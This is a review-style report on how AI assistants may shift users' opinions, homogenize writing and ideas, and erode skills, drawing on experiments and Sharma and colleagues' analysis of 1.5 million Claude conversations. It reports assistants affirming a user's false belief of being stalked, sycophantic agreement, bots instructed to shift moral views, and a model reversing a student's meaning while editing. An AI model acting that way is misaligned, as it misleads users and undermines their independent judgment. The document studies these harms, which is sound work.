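Divergence from a baseline is probably better for finding cases than for judging them. It would flag both Bob and the pianist, and someone would then have to ask other questions, such as whether they knew what was happening and whether what they came to believe was true.

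### Writing suggestions that change opinions

There is good experimental evidence that AI systems can shift people's views in the short term. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant configured to favour one side, and both their writing and their answers to a later survey moved towards that side.

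Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this work in 2026 with two experiments involving more than 2,500 people in total. Participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal or whether felons should be allowed to vote. Some received autocomplete suggestions that the researchers had biased toward one side. For example, someone who typed "In my view" might see a suggested ending that opposed the death penalty. Participants then rated their position from 1 to 5.

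People who saw the biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position than people who did not, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. This held even for those who accepted none of the suggested text. About three-quarters of the participants with AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. The researchers also tried warning people about the bias before and after the task, but "nothing helped," team member Mor Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

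It is a bit surprising that people moved towards suggestions they had rejected. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Writers with an AI assistant tend to stop retrieving ideas from memory and start evaluating and elaborating on the assistant's. Someone who deletes every suggestion may still have spent ten minutes thinking about one side's arguments.

These experiments used deliberately biased assistants and measured opinions soon afterwards, so they show only that influence is possible. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. They asked 200 US adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while a control group read a fixed set of AI-generated considerations. The researchers told the assistants not to recommend a decision or advocate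 any values.

Even so, the conversations shifted people's answers on a values questionnaire towards personal concerns and away from social ones, with effect sizes of 0.37 to 0.51 depending on the assistant. Most of the shift was towards values connected with personal advancement. Participants' opinions of the assistant did not predict whose answers shifted. The difference had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone did without AI.

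For a diffuse harm, it matters more that the effect disappeared than how large it was. Perhaps hundreds of such conversations would have a more lasting effect, but nothing in the experiment suggests this. Deliberate influence can last longer. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which a five-minute chat with a bot instructed to shift people's moral judgments had effects for two weeks, while neutral chats changed nothing.

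There is little evidence over longer periods, but it is somewhat reassuring. *PRISM-X* (2026) resurveyed people who had described in 2023 how they wanted AI systems to behave. By September 2025, the share using these systems daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, yet 92% agreed that their old statements still reflected their preferences. However, it is easy to agree with your own words when you are shown them, and people could want the same things from a chatbot even if what they want from life has changed. A better test would ask people to answer again without seeing their earlier answers.

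Developers are unlikely to come across such changes by accident, since most of their methods assume that users' preferences are fixed, as *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out.

### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of these problems in real use. They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are inauthentic, or their actions do not fit their values. They analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated three kinds of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

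Anthropic gives these rates for severe potential in its summary of the study:

- Reality distortion, about 1 in 1,300 conversations. For example, the assistant confirms a user's belief that government agents are stalking them.
- Value judgment distortion, about 1 in 2,100. For example, a user relies on the assistant to decide whether a partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion, about 1 in 6,000. For example, the assistant writes a user's messages to a romantic interest word for word, again and again.

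Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

If people have 100 million chatbot conversations a day, which Sharma and colleagues consider a conservative assumption, a rate of 1 in 2,100 means that about 48,000 conversations a day have severe potential for value judgment distortion. This estimate assumes that the rate for Claude applies to other assistants, which may not be true.

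The study counts conversations of the kind that could distort someone's values, whether or not they did. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user writing that a message the assistant had drafted "wasn't me". They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%. They found none for value judgments, the category closest to preference shaping.

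That result offers only limited reassurance, because the method was unlikely to detect a gradual change in values. The researchers examined each conversation separately, and to be detected, a problem had to be noticed and mentioned by the user in the same conversation. The ratings are also approximate. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but that is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

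The most interesting results concern approval, because the loop that affected Alice depends on it. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average where users seemed to have acted on a distorted value judgment or on a script from the assistant, often because they regretted it. Users who had come to hold false beliefs still gave high ratings, so a test based on later endorsement would have missed them.

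This supports the third step of the loop, in which people approve of answers that may be bad for them, but the evidence for the fourth step is weaker. Sharma and colleagues generated 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, then used a standard reward model to select the best. This selection did not make disempowering answers much more or less common.

Moderate and severe potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. The assistant's behaviour may have changed, users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have been leaving ratings.

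Anthropic emphasises that most of these users asked to be told what to do, or who was right, and accepted the answer with little resistance. This is another reason to doubt that "manipulation" is the right word.

### The competing names

None of the names for this harm does well on the five conditions for a lasting name. No institution needs any of them the way California needed "dark patterns". The table gives a rough judgment on the other four conditions.

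| Name | Recognisable case | Link to a familiar wrong | Clear difference from existing terms | Workable measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference shaping | Partly | No | No | No |
| Value drift | No | No | No | Partly |
| Cognitive-behavioural drift | Yes | No | No | No |
| Value collapse | No | Partly | No | No |
| Situational disempowerment | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |

"Preference shaping" is accurate, and a newcomer can guess what it means. But it fits advertising and parenting equally well, and Kanwal and Tran use it for legitimate public health work. Its best-known cases are also not obviously harmful. Kanwal and Tran mention a casual listener who becomes an obsessed fan after a weekend of YouTube recommendations, an experience many fans would say they enjoyed.

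"Value drift" conveys that the change is slow and that people may not notice it, but it also suggests that nobody is responsible. Researchers can measure part of the change with established questionnaires, such as the one Rahman and colleagues used, though these don't identify its cause. AI researchers also use the phrase for changes in a language model's values during training, as Bhatia and colleagues did in 2025, so a headline about value drift in AI could refer to the user or the machine.

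*Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) uses "cognitive–behavioral drift" for a gradual and often unnoticed shift, through repeated use of an AI system, to a state that a person would not normally have reached alone. Cognitive drift covers beliefs, confidence and interpretations. Behavioural drift covers what people do as a result, such as checking fewer facts or leaving more decisions to the assistant. The cases are vivid, including a user who spent weeks in a delusional conversation about a supposedly groundbreaking mathematical theory. But the term is so broad that it would be hard to say what it excludes, and changes in values are only a small part of it. It is a proposed framework with no agreed measure, and its name sounds related to cognitive behavioural therapy.

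"Value collapse" seems to have no settled definition for this harm. "Collapse" at least sounds bad, but it could mean that a person's values become simpler, that they stop guiding the person's decisions, or that everyone's values become the same. Tomašev and colleagues use "normative mode collapse" for a loss of diversity between groups, which is closer to homogenization. None of these describes Alice, whose values changed without collapsing.

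"Situational disempowerment" is the best supported of the five terms, with a definition, cases that users themselves regretted, and a published method that other companies could copy. It is also the least natural phrase. Sharma and colleagues explicitly say that it can happen to someone whose abilities are intact, whereas people hear "disempowerment" as a loss of power or ability. The definition also covers any inaccurate belief, so an assistant that gives someone the wrong train time very slightly disempowers them. And the term describes a state rather than the process of preference shaping, so a user whose values have fully changed may count as empowered again.

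This harm is also easy to confuse with "gradual disempowerment", Kulveit and colleagues' (2025) term for a whole society's loss of influence. They argue that as AI systems replace people in the economy and culture, people will become less able to keep those systems in line with human values. This could happen even if every individual had accurate beliefs and acted on authentic values. Sharma and colleagues think the two may be connected, because teams of people and AI systems could outcompete people working alone even when the teams' output no longer fits human values.

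## Is AI making writing and opinion more alike, and what is lost if it is?

AI assistance tends to make people's writing and ideas more alike, at least while they are using it. The average effect in experiments is small, and there is much less evidence of a similar effect on opinions.

Homogenization, unlike preference shaping, can only happen to a group. It is also different from a change in the group's average. Suppose five people rate their support for the death penalty at 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80 out of 100. If an assistant moves everyone up by 10 points, the average rises to 60, but this isn't homogenization because they disagree as much as before. If it moves them to 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60, this is homogenization because the range of views shrinks to a third of what it was, even though the average stays at 50.

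### Three ways AI could reduce variety

AI may make writing more alike partly because training narrows what a model writes. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) explains that a language model learns to predict the next word, which favours common continuations over rare ones. Companies then train the model further to follow instructions and please raters. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) reports that researchers have most consistently identified this later training as the main cause of narrow output. This may be because reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards the responses that most raters prefer. If 60% of raters prefer comparing time to a river and 40% prefer comparing it to a thief, the river gets the higher score, and a model trained to maximise its score has a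 reason to choose the river almost every time.

Many people also use the same few models. If a thousand people ask one chatbot for a slogan, they may get variations on a handful of ideas, far fewer than they would hear from their friends. Switching to another company's chatbot may not help much. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and found that different companies' models often came up with the same ideas. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the words "Elevate your iPhone with our". Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave the same creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people and found that the chatbots' answers were more alike than the people's.

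Finally, text that people wrote with AI returns as training data for later models. This sounds like a spiral towards sameness, but Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) show in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* that it need not be one. In their mathematical model, a writer with a preferred style *r* eventually settles on the style

*p* = (1 − λ) × *r* + λ × *q*

where *q* is the assistant's style and λ, between 0 and 1, is the pressure to conform to it. Suppose λ is 0.5 and two writers would naturally choose "however" over "but" 20% and 60% of the time, while the assistant does so 50% of the time. The writers end up at 35% and 55%, so the gap between them has halved from 40 points to 20. If the company keeps retraining the assistant on both writers' output, the assistant drifts to 40% and the writers end up at 30% and 50%. The gap is still 20 points. Retraining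 changed the style they converged towards but not how far they converged.

This result depends on the assumptions that everyone feels the same pressure to conform and that a retrained model faithfully copies the average of what people write. Real models tend to lose rare material when they train on AI-generated text, so the feedback could still reduce variety. Thejaswi and colleagues also find that assistants that adapt to each user can preserve differences between writers indefinitely.

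### Measuring variety

The commonest measure is the average similarity between pairs of texts. A program converts each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have nothing in common. For *n* texts,

average similarity = (sum of the similarities of all pairs) / (*n*(*n* − 1) / 2)

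Three essays make three pairs. If the pairs have similarities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the average is 0.6. If an assistant rewrites the essays and the similarities become 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the average rises to 0.8 because the essays have become more alike.

Jiang and colleagues had each model answer each request 50 times, and in 79% of cases the average similarity among one model's answers was above 0.8. For comparison, randomly paired answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. But any two answers to the same request will share a topic and much of their vocabulary, and they accept that the random pairs are not a matched baseline.

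In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer comparison than random pairs of answers. They paired answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored about 0.7 for similarity, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. The original same-request pairs passed 0.8 roughly two to three times as often. So the models do converge, but much less than the comparison with random pairs suggests.

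A proper baseline would be human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some in a small pilot, but suspected most of the submissions came from AI and did not use them.

Another approach is to count ideas instead of comparing texts. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers that use idea *i*, then

effective number of ideas = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

Four equally common ideas give an effective number of 4, but if one idea takes 85% of the answers and three others take 5% each, the effective number is only 1.8. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked 15 models for metaphors about time. Among the answers that settled on one metaphor, 85% compared time to a river, and the effective number was 1.86. These answers are repetitive, but the river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and people's answers might not be much more varied.

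### What experiments have found

The best overall estimate comes from de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026). Their paper, *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combines 61 effect sizes from 19 studies that compared people who used generative AI for creative work with people who did not. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of *d* = 0.334. Assuming both sets of scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a randomly chosen AI-assisted sample would be more uniform than a randomly chosen unassisted one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect.

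The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker in very open tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip. People's ideas also seemed to stay more alike in later tasks without AI. This persistence would matter a great deal for a diffuse harm, but only a few studies tested for it.

In *Generative AI and Creativity*, Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) found a much larger effect than De Rooij and Biskjaer did. AI reduced the diversity of ideas by 0.86 standard deviations, which means that ideas produced with AI would be less diverse than those produced without it in about 73% of random comparisons. This estimate rests on only six experiments from four studies, with 1,017 participants, and the results varied widely. Leaving out one outlier lowers the effect to 0.66. De Rooij and Biskjaer's smaller figure is probably the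 better guide, since it draws on about ten times as many effect sizes.

Holzner and colleagues also found that people working with AI produced ideas that were somewhat more creative (an effect size of 0.27). A person using AI can therefore see their own work improve while the group's ideas become less varied.

Rewriting is a different use of AI, because the person has already decided what to say. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied it in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, using 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students drafted in 2021, before ChatGPT. An expert commented on each draft, and the student then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The students made small changes in many directions, while the models made much larger changes, mostly in the same direction, towards a kind of essay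 none of the students had written.

This happened even when the researchers asked only for minimal edits. Those edits removed 31% to 56% of the pronouns, for example, as the models replaced personal stories with impersonal argument. One student had written that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because the perks did not outweigh the cons. Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, removed the uncertainty and reversed the reason, writing that America was not ready because the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

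If every essay moved the same distance in the same direction, the average would change but the essays would remain as far apart as before. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) measured variety itself. When language models polished people's texts, the variance in the complexity of the writing fell by 21% to 50%, depending on the model and the type of text. This is equivalent to a fall of 11% to 29% in the standard deviation.

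Rewriting essays with AI can make them more alike in some ways and more varied in others. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 1,375 student essays under three different instructions. The essays lost 70% to 78% of the variance in how they linked sentences and paragraphs, but they became more varied in the number of perspectives they considered. More specific instructions also turned a loss of variety in depth of argument into a gain. The researchers automated the rewriting, so it is unclear whether students would choose such instructions.

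*The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening* (Moon, Kushlev and colleagues) compares personal statements by 372,793 college applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release. The later essays used more varied words but expressed more similar ideas. Raters still judged them more creative, apparently because of the vocabulary, so an admissions officer could easily miss that the ideas had become more alike.

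### Was writing converging before AI?

Experiments can show what AI does to a text, but not how much of the similarity in published writing is due to AI. Sourati and colleagues studied more than 880,000 texts, including news articles, Reddit stories and political speeches. They found that variability in the writing dropped sharply when ChatGPT appeared and kept falling as people used AI more, according to Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026).

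Scientific English shows a different pattern. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained classifiers to guess authors' native languages from the abstracts of their papers. There were eight options, including British and American English, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. They tested the classifiers on 400 abstracts from each of three periods:

| Period | Accuracy, Qwen classifier | Accuracy, Gemma classifier |
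|---|---|---|
| Up to 2015 | 72.8% | 71.8% |
| 2016 to 2022 | 65.0% | 62.8% |
| 2023 to 2025 | 63.3% | 59.0% |

Scientists' English was evidently losing its national differences before ChatGPT had much time to affect it. The larger fall came around the arrival of neural machine translation, which Google released in 2016. The later fall was not statistically significant for either classifier.

This is good evidence that language models didn't cause the whole change, but weaker evidence that they had no effect. With 400 abstracts per period, the test could easily have missed a real fall of five percentage points. Utami and Sasano also had GPT-4o rewrite the oldest abstracts. One classifier's score on a standard measure that balances two kinds of error then fell from 0.73 to 0.46, a bigger drop than between the earliest and latest periods. They treat this as an upper limit on the models' effect,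 since few authors have a model rewrite everything.

The effect varied by language. British English became much harder to recognise, mostly because the classifiers mistook it for American English. Abstracts by Chinese authors remained easy to identify, perhaps because they were written with Chinese models, although nobody knows which tools the authors used.

Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) found even less sign of convergence in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, a study of 14,262 papers from a conference on human–computer interaction. The papers' vocabulary grew more varied. The amount of phrasing they shared began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT, but was back at its historical level by 2026. The vocabulary result is weaker evidence against convergence than the phrasing result because, as the college essays suggest, varied words can accompany similar ideas.

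### Are opinions converging too?

The experiments with biased writing suggestions showed that AI can shift people's average opinion. If millions of people used an assistant with the same bias, their opinions might well converge, but a shift in the average doesn't show whether opinions have become more alike.

In a second experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and randomly allowed 55 of them to use a chatbot. The share of neutral essays was 69% higher among those who relied heavily on it than in the group without access. However, participants with access chose how much to use it, and people with no strong view may be more willing to let a chatbot write for them. A neutral essay also does not prove that its author has become neutral. The heavy users rated their essays as less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with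 them as everyone else.

Most of the other evidence is about models. Sourati and colleagues review studies in which models mostly gave mainstream opinions and captured a group's average view but not the disagreement within it. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) collected 70 million factual claims from 27 models on 155 topics and calculated the effective number of different claims. They found that diversity had generally risen over three years, but every model's claims were still less diverse than those in the top 40 pages of a Google search. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones.

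Sycophancy may work against homogenization. An assistant that agrees with each user would leave a socialist and a libertarian at least as far apart as they were before. To find out which tendency is stronger, researchers could measure the spread of opinion over many months in groups with and without an assistant.

### When sameness is a benefit

Some loss of variety is an improvement. Nobody wants a wide range of opinions on the safe dose of a medicine. Peter and colleagues point out that training makes models less toxic and more accurate partly by removing some of the answers they could give. Shared conventions make writing easier to follow, and a student whose paragraphs now connect has gained something even if everyone else's do too. A Japanese scientist may be glad to write English that reviewers can't distinguish from a native speaker's. Uniformity is much worse when the shared answer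 is wrong, because everybody makes the same mistake.

Variety is most valuable when a group is searching for something and needs only one success. Suppose a company asks 20 employees for one product idea each, and each idea has a 5% chance of being excellent. If the ideas are independent, the chance of at least one excellent idea is 64%. Now suppose that AI raises each idea's chance to 7%, but the 20 employees produce only 5 distinct ideas between them. The company's chance of getting at least one excellent idea falls to 30%, even though each employee's idea is more likely to be excellent.

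Thejaswi and colleagues describe a similar problem in writing. A writer who adopts the standard style gets all the benefit of clarity and fluency, but other people share the loss of a distinctive voice. Writers can therefore conform more than is good for them as a group, even when each makes a sensible choice.

Writing style also reveals information about the writer. Scimex reports that researchers were worse at inferring people's personal traits from their writing after AI had edited it. That could hinder a psychologist looking for signs of depression, though some writers would welcome the added privacy.

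### Seven names

Researchers have proposed at least seven names in this area, and they apply to different things.

*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Thejaswi and colleagues credit Kleinberg and Raghavan with showing that this can benefit each decision-maker while making society worse off. It can lead to *outcome homogenization*, a term Bommasani and colleagues (2022) used for cases in which the same people get bad results from every system they deal with, such as a job applicant whom every employer's software rejects. That applicant is the clearest victim in this section, but neither term is really about writing or opinion.

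Wu and colleagues use *generative monoculture* to mean a narrowing of a model's output compared with its training data. Jiang and colleagues use *Artificial Hivemind* to mean repetition within one model and similarity between models, so the two terms overlap heavily. "Hivemind" is more memorable and has already reached the press, in The Decoder's *Study warns AI could homogenize human creativity*. But it suggests that people have begun to think as one, while the evidence behind it is about models.

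*Linguistic monoculture* is the only one of the seven terms that means a loss of variety in how people write. Thejaswi and colleagues limit it to style, not ideas, and define its measure as the average difference between pairs of writers. "Monoculture" brings to mind a familiar danger, a field of identical crops that one disease can destroy. But it does not suggest that anyone has been wronged, and here the people who lose variety gave it up themselves.

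*Knowledge collapse* is Andrew Peterson's term for a progressive narrowing of the information available to people. It could affect everyone, especially people not yet born, who would never know what had disappeared. There is no agreed way to measure what a whole society can find out. Wright and colleagues' method comes closest, but it measures the variety of claims that models make, and they found that this variety had mostly increased.

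*A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI* (Mollema, 2025) introduces the term *generative hermeneutical erasure* for the gradual loss of a community's own concepts and ways of knowing as language models present a mostly Western view as neutral. Unlike Carmita Wood, whose society lacked a concept she needed, these communities already have the concepts and could lose them. This is the only one of the seven terms whose definition names an injustice, and it identifies the victims as people with non-Western traditions of knowledge.

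Wright and colleagues provide some indirect support for the idea that AI is erasing concepts. On topics specific to one country, models' answers matched the English Wikipedia better than the local-language one. This shows a bias in the models' knowledge, but to demonstrate erasure, researchers would have to show that people had stopped using a concept because of AI.

No institution needs any of the seven terms, so they all fail the fifth condition for a lasting name. The table gives the most important other condition that each term fails as a name for more uniform writing or opinion.

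| Name | What it refers to | Who could claim to be a victim | Main condition missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic monoculture | Shared decision systems | People whom the shared system misjudges | A recognisable case in writing |
| Outcome homogenization | Results for people | Someone whom every system rejects | A recognisable case in writing |
| Generative monoculture | Models | Nobody directly | A link to a familiar wrong |
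| Linguistic monoculture | People's texts | Writers and readers in general | A link to a familiar wrong |
| Knowledge collapse | Knowledge | Everyone, including future generations | A workable measure |
| Artificial Hivemind | Models | Nobody directly | A clear difference from generative monoculture |
| Generative hermeneutical erasure | Communities' concepts | People with non-Western traditions of knowledge | A workable measure |

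The plain word "homogenization" may outlast all the other proposed terms because researchers in several fields already use it and it needs little explanation. But it does not specify what has become uniform, so a study of chatbots' metaphors and a study of voters' opinions could both report homogenization without measuring the same thing.

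## Do people lose skills when they hand work to AI?

People often learn less when AI does the work during practice. It is much less certain that experts lose skills they already have.

A test without the assistant can reveal a lost skill, but a bad result can mean several things. Suppose a hospital's AI system for reading scans breaks down, and a radiologist performs badly that day. There are at least four possible reasons:

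- Temporary dip: the radiologist is used to the system and needs a few hours to readjust.
- Deskilling: the radiologist used to read scans well, has lost the ability through lack of use, and is still worse after weeks without the system.
- Never-skilling: the radiologist trained with the system and never learned to read scans alone.
- Reduced persistence: the radiologist could read the difficult scans but gives up on them sooner than before.

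Most studies can detect only one or two of these.

### Fractions with and without help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. Roughly half had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. GPT-5 already had the solutions, so participants could get one just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed it without warning for the last three problems. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for skipping or for a wrong answer.

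On the last three problems, people who had used the assistant solved an average of 57%, compared with 74% for the control group. They also skipped 20% of the problems, compared with 11%.

The difference in solve rates is probably exaggerated by how the researchers excluded participants. To keep only people who could do basic fractions, they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But someone in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could still pass by copying the assistant's answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group (26%) and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group (3%). The control group therefore lost many of its weakest members, while the AI group kept most of its weakest.

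The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this problem. Everyone took a short pretest without AI, and the researchers excluded those who solved none of its three easy problems. The two groups then lost similar shares of their members, 11.7% and 12.9%. The solve rates were 0.71 after AI help and 0.77 without it (*d* = 0.20), a gap about a third as large as in the first experiment. The AI group skipped 10% of the problems and the control group 7%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

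The third experiment, which used reading comprehension questions, found larger differences. The AI group had a solve rate of 0.76, compared with 0.89 for the control group, and skipped 8% of the questions, compared with 1%. Overall, there is good evidence of a temporary dip and mixed evidence of reduced persistence.

In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues also asked people how they had used the assistant:

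| Main use of the assistant | Share of AI group | Solve rate afterwards | Skip rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 61% | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Hints or clarification | 27% | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| None | 12% | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Control group | – | 0.77 | 0.07 |

The researchers randomised only access to the assistant, and people chose how to use it, so the results don't establish that asking for answers does the damage or that asking for hints is safe. People who ignored the assistant worked unaided throughout, just like the control group, yet they did much better. They were probably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with, and people who asked for answers may have been worse at fractions or less motivated. The groups had similar pretest scores, but a pretest of three easy problems is a crude measure of ability.

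The same doubt applies to *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026). People who had asked AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without help, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked.

None of Liu and colleagues' experiments measured deskilling, because they tested people immediately after a single short session. The dip they found may partly reflect missed practice, since the control group had just solved more problems alone. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes unaided work feel harder. That feeling might build up over months, which would be a diffuse harm, or it might wear off within hours. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people while they used it and the researchers detected no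 later decline.

### Learning with the answers to hand

To test for never-skilling, researchers have to give people something new to learn. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues did this with nearly a thousand high school students. The students had four 90-minute mathematics sessions at a school in Turkey, according to PsyPost. Those who practised with an assistant much like ordinary ChatGPT got grades 48% higher than students without AI, but 17% lower after the researchers took the assistant away.

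Students who had used AI were also too optimistic about their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton, so they would be unlikely to complain. The experiment measured failure to acquire a skill, but it covered only a few topics over four sessions, which is much less than a whole education.

Experienced professionals can also learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI, and the AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average (*d* = 0.738). The AI group wasn't significantly faster at the tasks, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant.

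The gap between people with and without the AI assistant was largest for debugging, probably because those without it ran into more errors and had to fix them. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, and people without AI did better at every level of experience. Apparently, even experts can fail to learn a new skill without losing any they already have.

These experiments lasted hours at most. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for effects over several years in the records of ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They could not see who was using AI, so they compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot in seconds, with graph problems, which require the student to manipulate a plot on the screen.

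In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 26.9% in college and 31.3% in high school, but did not change detectably in Grade 5. No such fall occurred in supervised placement tests, where it is hard to use AI.

Rismanchian and colleagues examined 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions in supervised tests to find out whether students also knew less. The odds of a correct answer fell by 25% for word problems relative to graph problems. A drop of that size would lower a score of 70% on word problems to about 64%. In unsupervised tests, those odds rose by 85%, which is difficult to explain without AI.

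This is a quasi-experiment, so anything else that affected word problems but not graph problems after 2022 could distort the result. The estimate is also imprecise, since the data are compatible with a fall in the odds of anywhere from 2% to 44%. The result fits never-skilling best, but the tests cannot distinguish students who never learned the material from students who learned it and forgot it.

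*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes similar results from China. Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 secondary students over 30 months and estimated that adopting AI raised their homework scores and lowered their scores in closed-book exams. They also found longer-run penalties in entrance exams, which suggests the students did not catch up later. That study was not a randomised experiment either.

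### Do experts lose old skills?

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors then used it in only some procedures. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of those they performed without it in the three months after.

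If AI caused the fall, that is worrying because a missed adenoma can harm a patient. But the study was observational. It compared two periods and did not include a control group of centres that never adopted the system, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some or all of the fall. As The Week's *‘Deskilling’* points out, the researchers also did not check whether individual doctors got worse.

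It is also unclear whether this was deskilling or a temporary dip, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies that thirteen Norwegian doctors performed before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before the period and 27.2% after it. Inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9% before and 36.3% after. Neither change was statistically significant.

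This makes lasting deskilling less likely, but the trial was too small to rule it out. Its result for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study, so the two studies may not conflict.

Outside medicine, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) tracked how well 67 people recognised false news over four weeks. A chatbot made them 21% more accurate while they were using it, but by the fourth week their unaided accuracy on new items had fallen by 15 percentage points. Roughly a quarter of them thought they were improving, according to MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*. Since no group went the whole four weeks without AI, boredom or harder news items could also explain the decline.

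Even if particular skills fade, people's general mental abilities may not. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, distinguish skills, such as arithmetic, from basic abilities, such as working memory. Training programmes have mostly failed to improve basic abilities, which suggests they are hard to change in either direction. Cash and colleagues leave open whether decades of AI use, or use in early childhood, might still affect them. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, also treat irreversible cognitive decline caused by AI as an unproven hypothesis.

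### Hints and feedback

How an assistant helps seems to matter a lot. Some students in Bastani and colleagues' experiment used a version that probed their understanding with hints instead of giving them the answers. Their practice grades were 127% higher than those of students without AI, but their later unaided grades were about the same. The hints removed most of the harm, but a teacher who saw only the practice grades would have badly overestimated what these students had learned.

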